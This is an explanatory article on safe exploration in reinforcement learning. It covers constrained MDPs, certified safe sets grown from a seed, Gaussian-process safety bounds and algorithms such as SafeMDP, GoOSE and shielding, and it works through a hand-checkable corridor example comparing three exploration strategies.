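# Exploring for Reward and Exploring to Learn Safety in Safe Reinforcement Learning

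## Safe sets, seeds and certificates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the agent's behaviour, such as a slope that a rover must not climb. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can gather the experience it needs to learn when some of the actions it might try would wreck it or hurt somebody. Much of the work is aimed at robots, drones and planetary rovers, where a single bad action can end the experiment.

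### The decision problem and its limits

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) lists its five parts: a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in; a set of actions; transition probabilities, which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′; a reward function, which assigns a number to each transition; and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. At each time step the agent observes the state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the expected total discounted reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], and the agent's task is to find a policy with the highest value. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead is worth about 37% of the same reward now.

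A Markov decision process (MDP) allows the agent to try a ruinous action to learn its reward. A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a safety requirement, and the agent maximises reward only over the policies that meet it. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven ways to formulate this requirement. One of the most popular formulations assigns each step a cost c(s, a) and requires the expected discounted sum of costs to stay within a budget d. A stricter one uses a safety function g to score each state and requires g(s) ≥ h at every step, where h is the safety threshold.

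A limit on expected total cost is much weaker than a limit at every state. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, everything else costs 0, there is no discounting, and the budget is 0.01. A policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred satisfies the limit on expected total cost. It fails the per-state limit, because the crashed state violates g(s) ≥ h however rarely the agent reaches it. Wachi and colleagues note that the stricter forms usually reduce reward somewhat.

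A limit on total cost that must hold on every run, not just on average, can be converted into a limit at each step. The agent tracks the unspent budget η and requires each step's cost to fit within it. After a step with cost c, the remaining budget becomes (η − c)/γ_c, where γ_c is the discount factor for costs, so the per-step limit changes over the run.

It also matters when the limit applies. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) distinguishes safe deployment, where the finished policy must meet the constraint, from the stricter safe exploration, where the constraint must hold throughout training. Many CMDP algorithms guarantee only safe deployment, which is not enough for hardware that would break at the first failure during training. When the limit applies is independent of its form, though. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl,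 As and colleagues (2026) set a budget on expected total cost and require every policy that the agent deploys while learning to stay within it.

### Two meanings of safe exploration

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early statement, within AI safety, of the problem of exploring without doing harm. It describes exploration as taking actions that seem less than ideal on present information but help the agent learn about its environment. Common methods occasionally choose an action at random, or treat untried actions as if they were good, and neither approach accounts for danger. Yet a little prior knowledge often helps a great deal. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know almost nothing about tigers to see that the book is safer.

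Designers can hard-code responses to a few dangers, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues doubted that this would work for an agent running a power grid, where nobody could list every failure in advance. One of the more principled remedies they describe is bounded exploration, which means finding a region where even the worst action does limited or reversible harm and letting the agent explore freely inside it.

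A region of that kind keeps the agent safe, but if it never grows, it also limits what the agent can achieve. Safe exploration can therefore also mean exploring to find out what is safe. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) study an extreme case with no reward, where the agent's only task is to map the largest region it can safely reach, without entering an unsafe state on the way. Amodei and colleagues, by contrast, treat safety as a constraint on learning about something else.

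### Why verification needs a seed and some regularity

Suppose the agent knows neither the reward function r nor the safety function g in advance, and can only take noisy measurements of both at the states it visits. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point to two obstacles. First, the agent starts with no state or action it knows to be safe, so its first move may be unsafe. Second, if g can take any value anywhere, a measurement at one state gives no information about its neighbour. The agent could then test the neighbour only by entering it, which it must not do before it knows the neighbour is safe.

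The literature handles both obstacles by making assumptions. The seed set is a set of states that the designer knows to be safe before learning starts. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" without a safe starting point, but a single state meets their requirement if one of its actions leads back to it. The seed can also be a policy. Wendl and colleagues start from a cautious policy, trained on existing data or in a simulator, which they assume keeps within the cost budget. This policy also serves as a backup that takes over whenever the agent cannot verify a proposed action.

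Regularity means that similar states have similar safety. In its simplest version, Lipschitz continuity, there is a constant L such that g changes by at most L per unit of distance: |g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L·d(s, s′), where d is the distance between two states. Now let l(s′) be a lower bound on safety at s′, worked out from measurements. Then

g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ l(s′) − L·d(s, s′),

and so s is safe whenever l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h. The agent can certify s without ever having been there.

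If h = 0, L = 0.5 per metre and l(s′) = 1.2, every state within 2.4 metres of s′ passes. A state 2 metres away inherits a lower bound of only 0.2, so applying the rule again from that state reaches no further than the original circle. To certify states beyond the circle, the agent has to go to that state and measure. If the measurement raises the lower bound there to 0.9, every state within 1.8 metres of it passes, including some outside the original circle. Adding states in this way is called expansion. The verified safe set consists of the seed set and everything the agent has since certified.

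The argument that such an agent stays safe is an induction. The seed is safe by assumption. If every state in the current set is safe and the lower bounds are correct, the inequality above makes every newly added state safe too. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, apply this argument to an agent that moves only within its verified set. They conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, g(s) ≥ h holds at all time steps simultaneously, where δ is a failure probability the designer chooses. The guarantee depends on both L and the bounds, and if L is too small, the agent can certify unsafe states.

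### Bounds from noisy measurements

Because measurements are noisy, l(s′) has to come out of a statistical model. Much of this literature uses a Gaussian process, a model of an unknown function that gives a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) at every state. Its main ingredient is a kernel k(s, s′), which encodes how closely the values at two states go together, typically less closely the further apart they are. With the prior mean set to zero, and after measurements y at some number of states, the model predicts

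μ(s) = κ(s)ᵀ(K + ν²I)⁻¹y

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − κ(s)ᵀ(K + ν²I)⁻¹κ(s).

Here κ(s) is the vector of kernel values between s and the measured states, K is the matrix of kernel values among the measured states, I is the identity matrix and ν² is the noise variance. The lower bound on safety is l(s) = μ(s) − β·σ(s) and the upper bound is u(s) = μ(s) + β·σ(s), where the multiplier β sets the degree of caution.

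Suppose an agent has one measurement, y = 2, with k(s, s) = 1, a noise variance of 0.01, β = 2 and a safety threshold of h = 0.5. A nearby state with kernel value 0.9 has a mean of 1.78 and a standard deviation of 0.44, which gives bounds of 0.89 and 2.67. The lower bound is above the threshold, so the state counts as safe. A state further off, with kernel value 0.5, has a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.87, which gives bounds of −0.74 and 2.73. The agent may not go there because the lower bound is below the threshold, even though the mean is about twice the threshold.

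β must be chosen so that the bounds hold at all states and times at once. Wachi and Sui write the multiplier as the square root of β and set β from the noise level, the allowed failure probability, a bound on how irregular g can be, and the most information that the measurements so far could have yielded about g. Algorithms in this family also keep the tightest bounds found so far, so that a later unlucky reading does not remove a verified state from the safe set.

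Bounds can also come from methods other than Gaussian processes. Updating a Gaussian process takes time that grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues instead use the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby readings whose update time does not grow with the amount of data. Their interval has a half-width of Lλ plus a noise term, where λ is the radius of the averaging. The noise term shrinks as readings accumulate, but Lλ remains because readings from up to λ away can differ from the true value by that much.

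Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so it shrinks as data accumulates, while the noise in a single reading stays the same however many measurements are taken. Epistemic uncertainty can also concern how the world responds to actions. Wendl and colleagues maintain a set of plausible models of the dynamics, all within β standard deviations of the learned one, and assess their cautious starting policy by its expected cost under the worst model in the set. This makes it possible to certify a policy as well as a state.

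The lower and upper bounds give rise to two sets. The pessimistic safe set contains the states that pass the Lipschitz rule with the lower bound l, and which are therefore safe even on the worst estimate consistent with the data. The optimistic safe set replaces l with the upper bound u and so contains what could be safe on the best estimate. (In practice, researchers often skip L and compare each state's own bounds with the threshold, as in the example with one measurement. There the nearby state belongs to both sets and the further one only to the optimistic set.)

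The agent may act only in the pessimistic set, which is the verified safe set when the evidence is statistical. States outside the optimistic set could not be verified even if future readings were as favorable as the data allow, so Murali and colleagues drop them from the search. States in the optimistic set but not the pessimistic set may be worth investigating, and a verified state is an expander if measuring it could add some of them to the pessimistic set.

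### Getting there and getting back

A state can satisfy g(s) ≥ h and still be a trap, like a gently sloping ski valley with no lift out. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) built its definition of safety around this point. Most exploration algorithms with guarantees assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can eventually undo every mistake. This assumption fails for most physical systems, since a helicopter, for example, cannot undo a crash.

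They instead require that the agent be able to return home. The agent follows its exploring policy until a random recall time, then switches to a return policy. The exploring policy is δ-safe if some return policy brings the agent back to its home state with probability at least δ. (Here δ is a level of safety, close to 1, whereas Murali and colleagues used δ for a probability of failure.) This probability accounts for both randomness in the environment and the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in, and the same return policy must be used in every environment the agent thinks possible. If a state has two exits and the agent cannot tell which one leads home, entering that state is unsafe even though a way back exists.

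Moldovan and Abbeel also argue that safety is a property of policies, not only of states. They construct a small MDP in which a safe policy and an unsafe one pass through the same state and use the same action there, but differ in how often the agent runs the risk. Under this more general definition, deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is likely to work in every case. They therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, and accept that the agent will sometimes turn down safe exploration.

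Such caution helped the agent explore more in their simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km stretch of Mars. With ordinary exploration, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, and over 15,000 steps it reduced the entropy of the height map, a measure of how much remained unknown, by 3,214. The reduction was 7,680 with δ = 0.98, 12,660 with 0.90 and 35,975 with 0.70. The requirement to be able to return kept the rover mobile, though it mapped a good deal more each time that requirement was loosened. These results come from a single terrain, whose craters favour an agent that takes into account whether it can get out.

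Turchetta and colleagues turn the idea into a test on sets of states. They assume that transitions are deterministic and that the agent knows them, so a return path that works once always works, and the number of visits no longer matters. A new state must meet three conditions to enter the verified safe set. It must pass the Lipschitz rule, be reachable by one action from the current set, and be returnable, meaning that some path leads from it back to the current set through states that also pass the rule.

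Their experiment on a 120 by 70 metre patch of Martian terrain shows that the rover needed both requirements. The rover fails if it attempts a slope steeper than 30 degrees. With only the slope limit, it never attempted one, but it soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. With only the return requirement, it crossed the rim of a crater and then took an unsafe action. With both, it explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations.

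Repeating these checks until they add no more states yields the largest set that any algorithm could verify from a given seed without entering an unsafe state. If the rover cannot cross a ravine, safe ground on the far side is outside this set, even if the reward there is high. A safe learner can therefore do no better than the best policy within this set, which may earn much less reward than the best safe policy in the whole environment.

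### What to do with the next step

An agent inside its verified safe set can use its next step to collect known reward. It can also try uncertain behaviour within the set that might yield more reward, which is reward-seeking exploration, or take a measurement at one state to learn about the safety of others, which is safety-learning exploration. Ordinary reinforcement learning balances only exploitation against exploration. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, describe the safe version as an extended form of the same dilemma, since the agent must also decide when to enlarge the safe set.

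Safety is seldom the goal in itself. Wachi and Sui remark that the safest policy is often to stay put. But an agent that never enlarges its safe set is limited to the best its seed allows, while one that tries to map every safe state may spend most of its steps on states it will never use. In the setting of Murali and colleagues, the agent measures reward and safety together, so it can learn about both from one visit. However, the state whose reward is most uncertain need not be near the edge of the verified set, and the agent can visit only one state at a time.

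## A worked example with three ways of exploring

An invented example, simple enough to check by hand, shows how much depends on that choice. A robot is in a corridor of eleven cells, and three agents take turns in it. All three enter only verified cells, but each picks the next one differently.

| Way of exploring | What the agent does next | When it learns about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking exploration | Tries uncertain behaviour inside the verified safe set that might yield more reward | Only by accident, in places it visits for their reward |
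| Safety-learning exploration | Chooses safe behaviour for what it reveals about where safety holds | All the time, whatever the reward |
| Goal-directed safety learning | Heads for the option with the best reward, and measures first if that option is unverified | Only when the reward objective wants an unverified option |

At first the agents know every reward in advance, so the reward-seeker has none to investigate and goes to the best cell it is allowed to enter.

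The second agent, the full mapper, follows SafeMDP, the algorithm that Turchetta and colleagues published in 2016. It considers all the expanders, picks the one with the widest gap between its upper and lower safety bounds, and walks there by the shortest safe path. It stops when no expander is left whose safety is uncertain.

The goal-directed explorer follows GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), which Turchetta and colleagues introduced in 2019. GoOSE is an add-on to an algorithm that ignores safety. That algorithm proposes a decision from the optimistic safe set. If the decision is verified, the agent carries it out. If not, the agent takes measurements inside the verified set until it has verified the decision or ruled it out. If it rules the decision out, it asks the algorithm for another.

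### The corridor

The cells are numbered 0 to 10, and the agent starts at cell 5, the seed, which it has already measured. At each step it moves one cell or stays. Safety must be at least h = 0 and changes by at most L = 1 per cell. When the agent enters a cell, it measures the cell's safety to within 0.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every reading is exactly right. The agent does not know this, so it subtracts 0.2 from each reading to get a lower bound. If a cell's lower bound is 1.1, the agent can use the Lipschitz rule to verify that every cell within a distance of 1.1 is safe.

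| Cell | True safety | Reward | Lower bound once measured | Cells this verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0, 2 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0, 1, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2, 4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 3, 5 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 4, 6 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 5, 7 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 6, 8 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 7, 9 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | none |
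| 10 | −0.5 | 0 | never measured | none |

The set-up resembles the grid worlds of Murali and colleagues, where the agent also moves one cell or stays and knows L.

All three agents begin with the same knowledge. The measurement at cell 5 verifies cells 4 and 6, so the verified safe set is {4, 5, 6}. Measurement error could instead have produced a reading of 1.1 at cell 5, which would have given a lower bound of 0.9 and confined every agent to cell 5 until it got a better reading.

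Cell 8 has the highest reward, but it is three cells away from the seed, so its safety value could be anywhere from 1.1 − 3 = −1.9 to 1.5 + 3 = 4.5. The cell therefore belongs to the optimistic safe set but not to the pessimistic one.

### Three routes

The reward-seeker compares the three cells it may enter, which give rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. It moves to cell 4 and stays there. Its measurement at cell 4 also verifies cell 3, but the reward there is only 0.1, so the agent has no reason to go. It never measures cell 6, so it never verifies cells 7 or 8. Wendl and colleagues describe the general problem that the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and enlarging the set can require measurements where the agent expects little reward. In this example, the path to the best cell goes through two cells with rewards of 0.2 and 0.3.

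The full mapper ignores reward at first. Cells 4 and 6 are equally uncertain, since the measurement at cell 5 puts the safety of each between 0.1 and 2.5. Suppose the mapper breaks ties by choosing the nearest cell, or the left one if two are equally near. It measures cells 4, 3 and 2. The measurement at cell 2 is high enough to verify cells 0 and 1, and the corridor ends at cell 0, so measuring either of them could not verify anything new. The mapper walks back through cells 3, 4 and 5 and measures 6, 7, 8 and 9. At cell 9 even the upper bound, 0.6, is too low to verify cell 10, so no expander remains. The mapper has measured seven new cells. It now takes reward into account, steps back to cell 8 and stays there.

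The trip to cell 9 is safe only because every move in this corridor takes the agent exactly where it intended to go. On a slippery floor, a robot stepping from 8 to 9 might slide into 10. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) handles such random movement by admitting a state only if the agent can both reach it and return without breaking the safety limit.

The goal-directed explorer starts from the proposal "go to cell 8". Because cell 8 is unverified, the explorer looks for a measurement that would help verify it. It measures cell 6, which verifies cell 7, and then measures cell 7, which verifies cell 8. It then enters cell 8 and stays there. It learns nothing about cells 0 to 4 beyond what the first measurement showed, and it never finds out that cell 10 is dangerous.

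### What each route earns

An agent collects the reward of the cell it occupies after each step, including steps on which it stays, and discounting starts with the second reward. The reward-seeker earns

0.6 + 0.6γ + 0.6γ² + … = 0.6/(1 − γ).

The goal-directed explorer earns

0.2 + 0.3γ + γ²/(1 − γ).

The full mapper collects rewards of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 0.4 over its first ten steps, before discounting. It then stays at cell 8, which adds γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) to its discounted return.

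| Agent | New cells measured before settling | Final cell | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | none | 4 | 6.00 | 60.0 |
| Full mapper | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 5.85 | 94.1 |
| Goal-directed explorer | 6, 7 | 8 | 8.57 | 98.5 |

At a discount of 0.9, the full mapper finds the best cell in the corridor but earns less than the reward-seeker, which takes one step and stays put. The mapper takes ten steps to settle at cell 8, and by then each unit of reward is worth only 0.35. At a discount of 0.99, each unit is worth 0.90 at that point, and the mapper earns much more than the reward-seeker. The two agents break even at a discount of about 0.905. The goal-directed explorer overtakes the reward-seeker at a much lower discount, about 0.69, because it needs only two low-reward steps to reach cell 8.

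The order in which the mapper visits the cells also affects its return. If it broke ties by going right, it would find cell 8 on its third step, but it would then leave to map the left-hand side and come back much later. Its return at 0.9 would drop to 5.37. A stricter stopping rule would lower the return further. The method of Murali and colleagues keeps exploring until the uncertainty at every verified state is below a chosen level, even when no expander is left. In the corridor, that could send the agent from cell 9 back to cell 0, for a return of about 4.03.

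The full mapper and the goal-directed explorer end up in the same cell, so both have zero simple regret, the shortfall of the final policy from the best one. A guarantee about the final policy therefore does not distinguish them, but cumulative regret, the shortfall summed over all of learning, does. Without discounting, the mapper collects 3.9 in its first ten steps and the goal-directed explorer collects 8.5, as much as an agent that knew the safety of every cell would collect. Wendl and colleagues object to methods that expand first and seek reward later because a guarantee on simple regret allows arbitrarily poor performance during learning. However, the mapper's cumulative regret stops growing at 4.6, while the reward-seeker's grows by 0.4 at every step forever and is the larger of the two by the sixteenth step.

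### Stopping the map early

The mapper could stop mapping once it had verified cell 8, since no other cell can give a higher reward. It would then skip the detour to cell 9 and earn 6.09 at a discount factor of 0.9, slightly more than the reward-seeker. Wachi and Sui use a rule of this kind in their algorithm, SNO-MDP, which maps safety first and then optimises reward. The algorithm plans using the lowest plausible reward for verified states and the highest plausible reward for unverified states that might be safe. If the best plan still stays inside the verified set, the agent stops mapping.

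They tested it on a simulated 40 by 30 grid of Martian terrain, also with a discount of 0.9, and scored each method against an agent that knew all rewards and safety values in advance. Full mapping followed by reward optimisation scored 0.49, and adding the early-stopping rule raised this to 0.78. A method from *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) scored 0.59. It explores a state only if the visit would add substantially to what the agent knows about achievable reward.

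The ranking is the same as in the corridor, where the full mapper, the reward-seeker and the early-stopping mapper earn 68%, 70% and 71% of the best possible return. The comparison is loose, because the 2018 method is more sophisticated than the corridor's reward-seeker and the rover had to learn its rewards. In a second simulation, with a discount of 0.99, Wachi and Sui found that the 2018 method sometimes got stuck in a local optimum because it had not expanded the safe region enough, which is also the reward-seeker's problem at cell 4.

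### When the target cannot be verified

The goal-directed explorer does well partly because its target can be verified as safe. Suppose instead that the true safety of cell 7 were 0.7, with everything else unchanged. The explorer measures cell 6, then cell 7, and finds that the safety of cell 7 is between 0.5 and 0.9. Even the upper bound is too low to verify that cell 8, one step away, is safe. The explorer gives up on cell 8, and the next best cell is cell 4, three steps back.

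At a discount of 0.9, the goal-directed explorer's return is now 4.93. The reward-seeker, which never set out for cell 8, gets 6.00, and the full mapper gets 4.15. At a discount of 0.99, the explorer gets 58.8 and the reward-seeker 60.0, so the wasted trip makes little difference. Goal-directed safety learning avoids measurements that are irrelevant to its target, but the explorer can still pick a target that it will never reach.

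Cell 8 is safe in this variant, with a true safety of 1.3. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) summarises GoOSE as gathering data until it determines that the proposal is either safe or unsafe, but "unsafe" is too strong here because the explorer has learned only that it cannot verify cell 8's safety from the cells it can enter.

### When the rewards are unknown

The next example uses the original corridor, but the agents do not know the rewards, except that cell 5 pays 0.5 and no cell pays more than 1. They learn a cell's reward when they enter it. *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (2011) describes R-MAX, an algorithm for this situation. R-MAX starts with a model in which every action in every state pays the maximum reward, so an agent explores just by trying to collect the reward the model predicts.

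A reward-seeker of this type assumes a reward of 1 in every verified cell that it has not visited. It moves to cell 4 and finds 0.6. In the first version it stayed there, but now it also assumes a reward of 1 in cell 6, so it will eventually go there. It first tries cell 3, which its measurement at cell 4 verified, and then cells 2, 1 and 0, finding 0.1 in each. Then it walks back to cell 6. The reward there is only 0.2, but the visit also measures safety and verifies cell 7 by accident. The agent assumes a reward of 1 in cell 7 too, so it goes there. Its measurement there verifies cell 8, where it finds a reward of 1 and stays.

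The agent has reached the best cell without ever choosing a measurement to learn about safety. The detour to the left lowered its return to 4.51 at a discount of 0.9 and 91.4 at 0.99. If it had happened to try cell 6 before cell 4, it would have gone straight to cell 8 and earned 8.57 at 0.9, as much as the goal-directed explorer earned when it knew the rewards.

The goal-directed explorer loses its advantage in this version because it can no longer identify cell 8 as its goal. It ranks all unvisited cells that might be safe equally. If it always proposes the nearest one and goes left when two are equally near, it takes the same route as the optimistic reward-seeker and earns the same 4.51. The full mapper never used the rewards to choose its route, so it still earns 5.85, which is now the highest of the three. It also earns the most at 0.99, with 94.1, because it never walks to the end of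 the corridor to observe the rewards in cells 0 and 1.

The optimistic agent's accidental discovery of cell 8 depends on two of its features. First, it keeps updating its verified set as measurements arrive. If the designers had fixed the set at cells 4, 5 and 6, the agent would have tried both neighbours of cell 5 and then returned to cell 4 permanently. Second, it assumes that the cells it has not tried offer enough reward to be worth trying. An agent that expected at most 0.6 from them would find 0.6 at cell 4 and stay there.

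## Seeking reward inside a region verified in advance

The reward-seeker in the corridor got stuck at cell 4 because it began with only three verified cells. Designers with an accurate model of the corridor could have worked out before the robot moved that cells 0 to 9 are safe. They would then have needed to block only the step from cell 9 to cell 10. The reward-seeker would have walked straight to cell 8 and matched the goal-directed explorer's return without making any safety measurements.

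The argument for fixing the region first is that designers can settle safety by computation and leave the agent an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The safety guarantee holds from the first step with any learning algorithm, and the agent spends no time finding out what is safe. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) add in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that one safety filter can serve any number of tasks, as long as the dynamics and the set of failures stay the same.

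### Computing the region

The computation has to look ahead because an unsafe state can become unavoidable before it occurs. A car heading for a cliff, for example, is still unharmed when it gets too close to stop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats safety as a game. The environment chooses what happens, the system chooses how to act, and the system wins if no unsafe state ever occurs. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. The algorithm for finding it starts with every state that is not itself unsafe, removes each state from which the environment can force the system out of the set, and repeats the removal until no such states remain. A shield is the component that keeps the agent inside this region.

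The game needs only a coarse model of the environment with finitely many states, provided the model allows for everything the real environment might do. The rules can also cover sequences of events. For example, a rule can require a valve to stay open for at least three seconds once it has opened.

For robots with continuous states, the equivalent of the winning region is a controlled-invariant set, in which some policy can keep the system forever. Reachability analysis computes the largest such set by solving an equation much like the one for value functions. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact method does not scale beyond six state dimensions. A control barrier function starts from a known safe set, which may be smaller than the largest one, and limits how fast the system can approach the set's boundary.

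A designer can also prove a rule for accepting actions. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, use a controller monitor, a formula that accepts or rejects each proposed action. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks that a system taking only accepted actions never becomes unsafe. Their simplest example is a vehicle approaching an obstacle in a straight line. Its speed is v, it can brake at a rate B, and it chooses a new acceleration a at least every T seconds. If d is the gap to the obstacle, less an allowance for errors in perception, the monitor accepts a when

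2Bd > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv).

This means the vehicle could accelerate at rate a for T seconds, then brake, and still stop in time. Suppose B = 2 m/s², T = 1 second, v = 4 m/s and d = 10 metres. A vehicle that coasts covers 4 metres in the next second and needs another 4 to stop, so the monitor accepts coasting. A vehicle that accelerates at 1 m/s² covers 4.5 metres and needs another 6.25 to stop, for a total of 10.75 metres, so the monitor rejects that acceleration. The highest acceleration it accepts is about 0.74 m/s².

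### Masking, replacement and projection

Suppose the learner favours an acceleration of 1.5 m/s². *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to stop the learner from choosing it.

| Method | What happens | What the learner experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The learner can choose only from −2 to 0.74 m/s² | The true result of each action it chooses |
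| Replacement | The vehicle brakes, or takes a random acceleration from the permitted range | The result of a substitute that may have little to do with its choice |
| Projection | The vehicle accelerates at 0.74 m/s² | The same result for every choice above 0.74 |

Masking gives the learner the cleanest data, because the vehicle always takes the action the learner chooses. However, the shield must compute the whole set of permitted actions at every step, and the learning algorithm must handle a set that keeps changing. Both are easy with a handful of discrete actions and harder with continuous ones.

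Replacement can work by checking only the proposed action. If that action fails the check, a backup controller takes over or the filter picks a permitted action at random. Krasowski and colleagues note that a backup controller is the only feasible option when there is no time to compute the set of permitted actions. But if the substitute is always the same, the learner gets the same result whether it proposes an unsafe action or the substitute, so it has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Hunt and colleagues prefer random substitutes because they expect the more variable results to discourage unsafe proposals.

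Projection finds the permitted action closest to the proposal:

ã = argmin dist(a, â), over all â that the monitor accepts.

This changes the proposal as little as possible, but it also makes different proposals look alike. Accelerations of 0.8, 1.5 and 3 m/s² all become 0.74, with the same reward and the same next state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. It is a problem for the many algorithms that train a critic to estimate each action's value and then shift the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. An accurate critic gives every proposal above 0.74 the same value, so if the best acceleration were 0.2, the estimates around a proposal of 1.5 would not indicate that the policy should accelerate less.

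Another option is to make the projection part of the policy, so that the algorithm accounts for it when updating the policy's parameters. The problem remains, because a small change to an unsafe proposal may not change the projected action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same optimal value, but they found that the learner does not always reach it. With TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, treating the projection as part of the environment worked clearly better on three of four simulated control tasks and about as well on the fourth. One likely reason is that a learned critic is imperfect and so not completely flat in the blocked direction, whereas the projection's derivative in that direction is always zero.

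A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, such as w‖a − ã‖², where w is a weight. In principle this leaves the best safe policy unchanged, because a policy that proposes only permitted actions is never penalized and no other policy gains from the penalty. In practice, Markgraf and colleagues found that large penalties could badly reduce performance on a pendulum task. Penalties also slightly lowered the return of A2C in a navigation task where the best route passes close to obstacles. A2C's policy picks actions at random around a mean, so it can hardly stay near the boundary without sometimes overstepping it and being penalized.

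Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, and all three kept the system safe. Replacement did best on average across five learning algorithms, and adding a penalty improved results further. In both tasks the agent earns reward by holding a steady position, which is also safe, so the ranking may not hold for tasks where the reward lies near the edge of the permitted region.

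Designers can also change what the learner records. In *Guardian*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let a learner propose the action it expects to earn the most reward, project that proposal onto a predefined set of safe actions, and store the action actually taken. The learner considers only permitted actions when it estimates the value of the next state. Because the stored actions are the ones taken, the data match the real environment, but the new experience contains nothing about rejected actions, so the critic has to extrapolate to them.

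Cai and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this value update is a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge on the optimal values for the restricted problem. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of experience per game, their system had a mean normalised score of 3.02, which was 45% higher than earlier methods that combine stored and new data. The result suggests that a filter need not reduce the reward an agent earns, although the system also sampled its data differently, so the improvement may not be due to the filter.

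### When the best filtered policy is the best safe policy

Hunt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, seeking reward behind a filter leads to the best safe policy. Let C(s, a) be true when action a is safe in state s. A policy is safe if it never gives a positive probability to an action for which C is false. The wrapped environment has the same states and actions as the original, but replaces each unsafe action with a safe one chosen uniformly at random. Its reward function is

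R′(s, a) = R(s, a) if C(s, a) is true, and otherwise the average of R(s, a′) over the safe actions a′.

The transition probabilities change in the same way.

The proof compares policies in the two environments. A safe policy never triggers a replacement, so it gets the same return in both. Conversely, every policy in the wrapped environment behaves the same as some safe policy in the original. If a policy proposes an unsafe action with probability 0.3 and three safe actions are available, the matching safe policy adds 0.1 to the probability of each. The highest return in the wrapped environment is therefore the highest that any safe policy can get in the original. A learner that converges to the optimum of the wrapped environment converges to the highest-reward safe policy.

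Hunt and colleagues assume that the learner converges in the original environment, but their proof requires it to converge in the wrapped one, which does not follow automatically. It does follow for algorithms such as tabular Q-learning, whose convergence proofs cover both environments if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Markgraf and colleagues caution that learners rarely find optimal policies when states and actions are continuous.

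The other premises concern safety. The agent works from images, and an object detector must locate every safety-relevant object to within a known error. The agent must start in a safe state, and every state it reaches by safe actions must offer at least one more safe action. The model of the dynamics must include every transition that can happen. It may also include transitions that cannot happen, but then the monitor may reject safe actions. The model can leave out anything that affects only the reward.

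In the theorem, "safe" means that C is exactly right about the original environment. A real monitor accepts only the actions it can verify, which Krasowski and colleagues describe as a subset of the truly safe ones. The proof still works if "accepted" replaces "safe" throughout, but it then shows only that the learner finds the best policy among those the monitor accepts.

Hunt and colleagues tested a standard learning algorithm, PPO, with and without their monitor. The figures are medians of at least four runs.

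| Task | Final reward without monitor | Final reward with monitor | Unsafe actions without monitor | Unsafe actions with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting objects | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Following another car | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reaching a goal | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Clearing up messes | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

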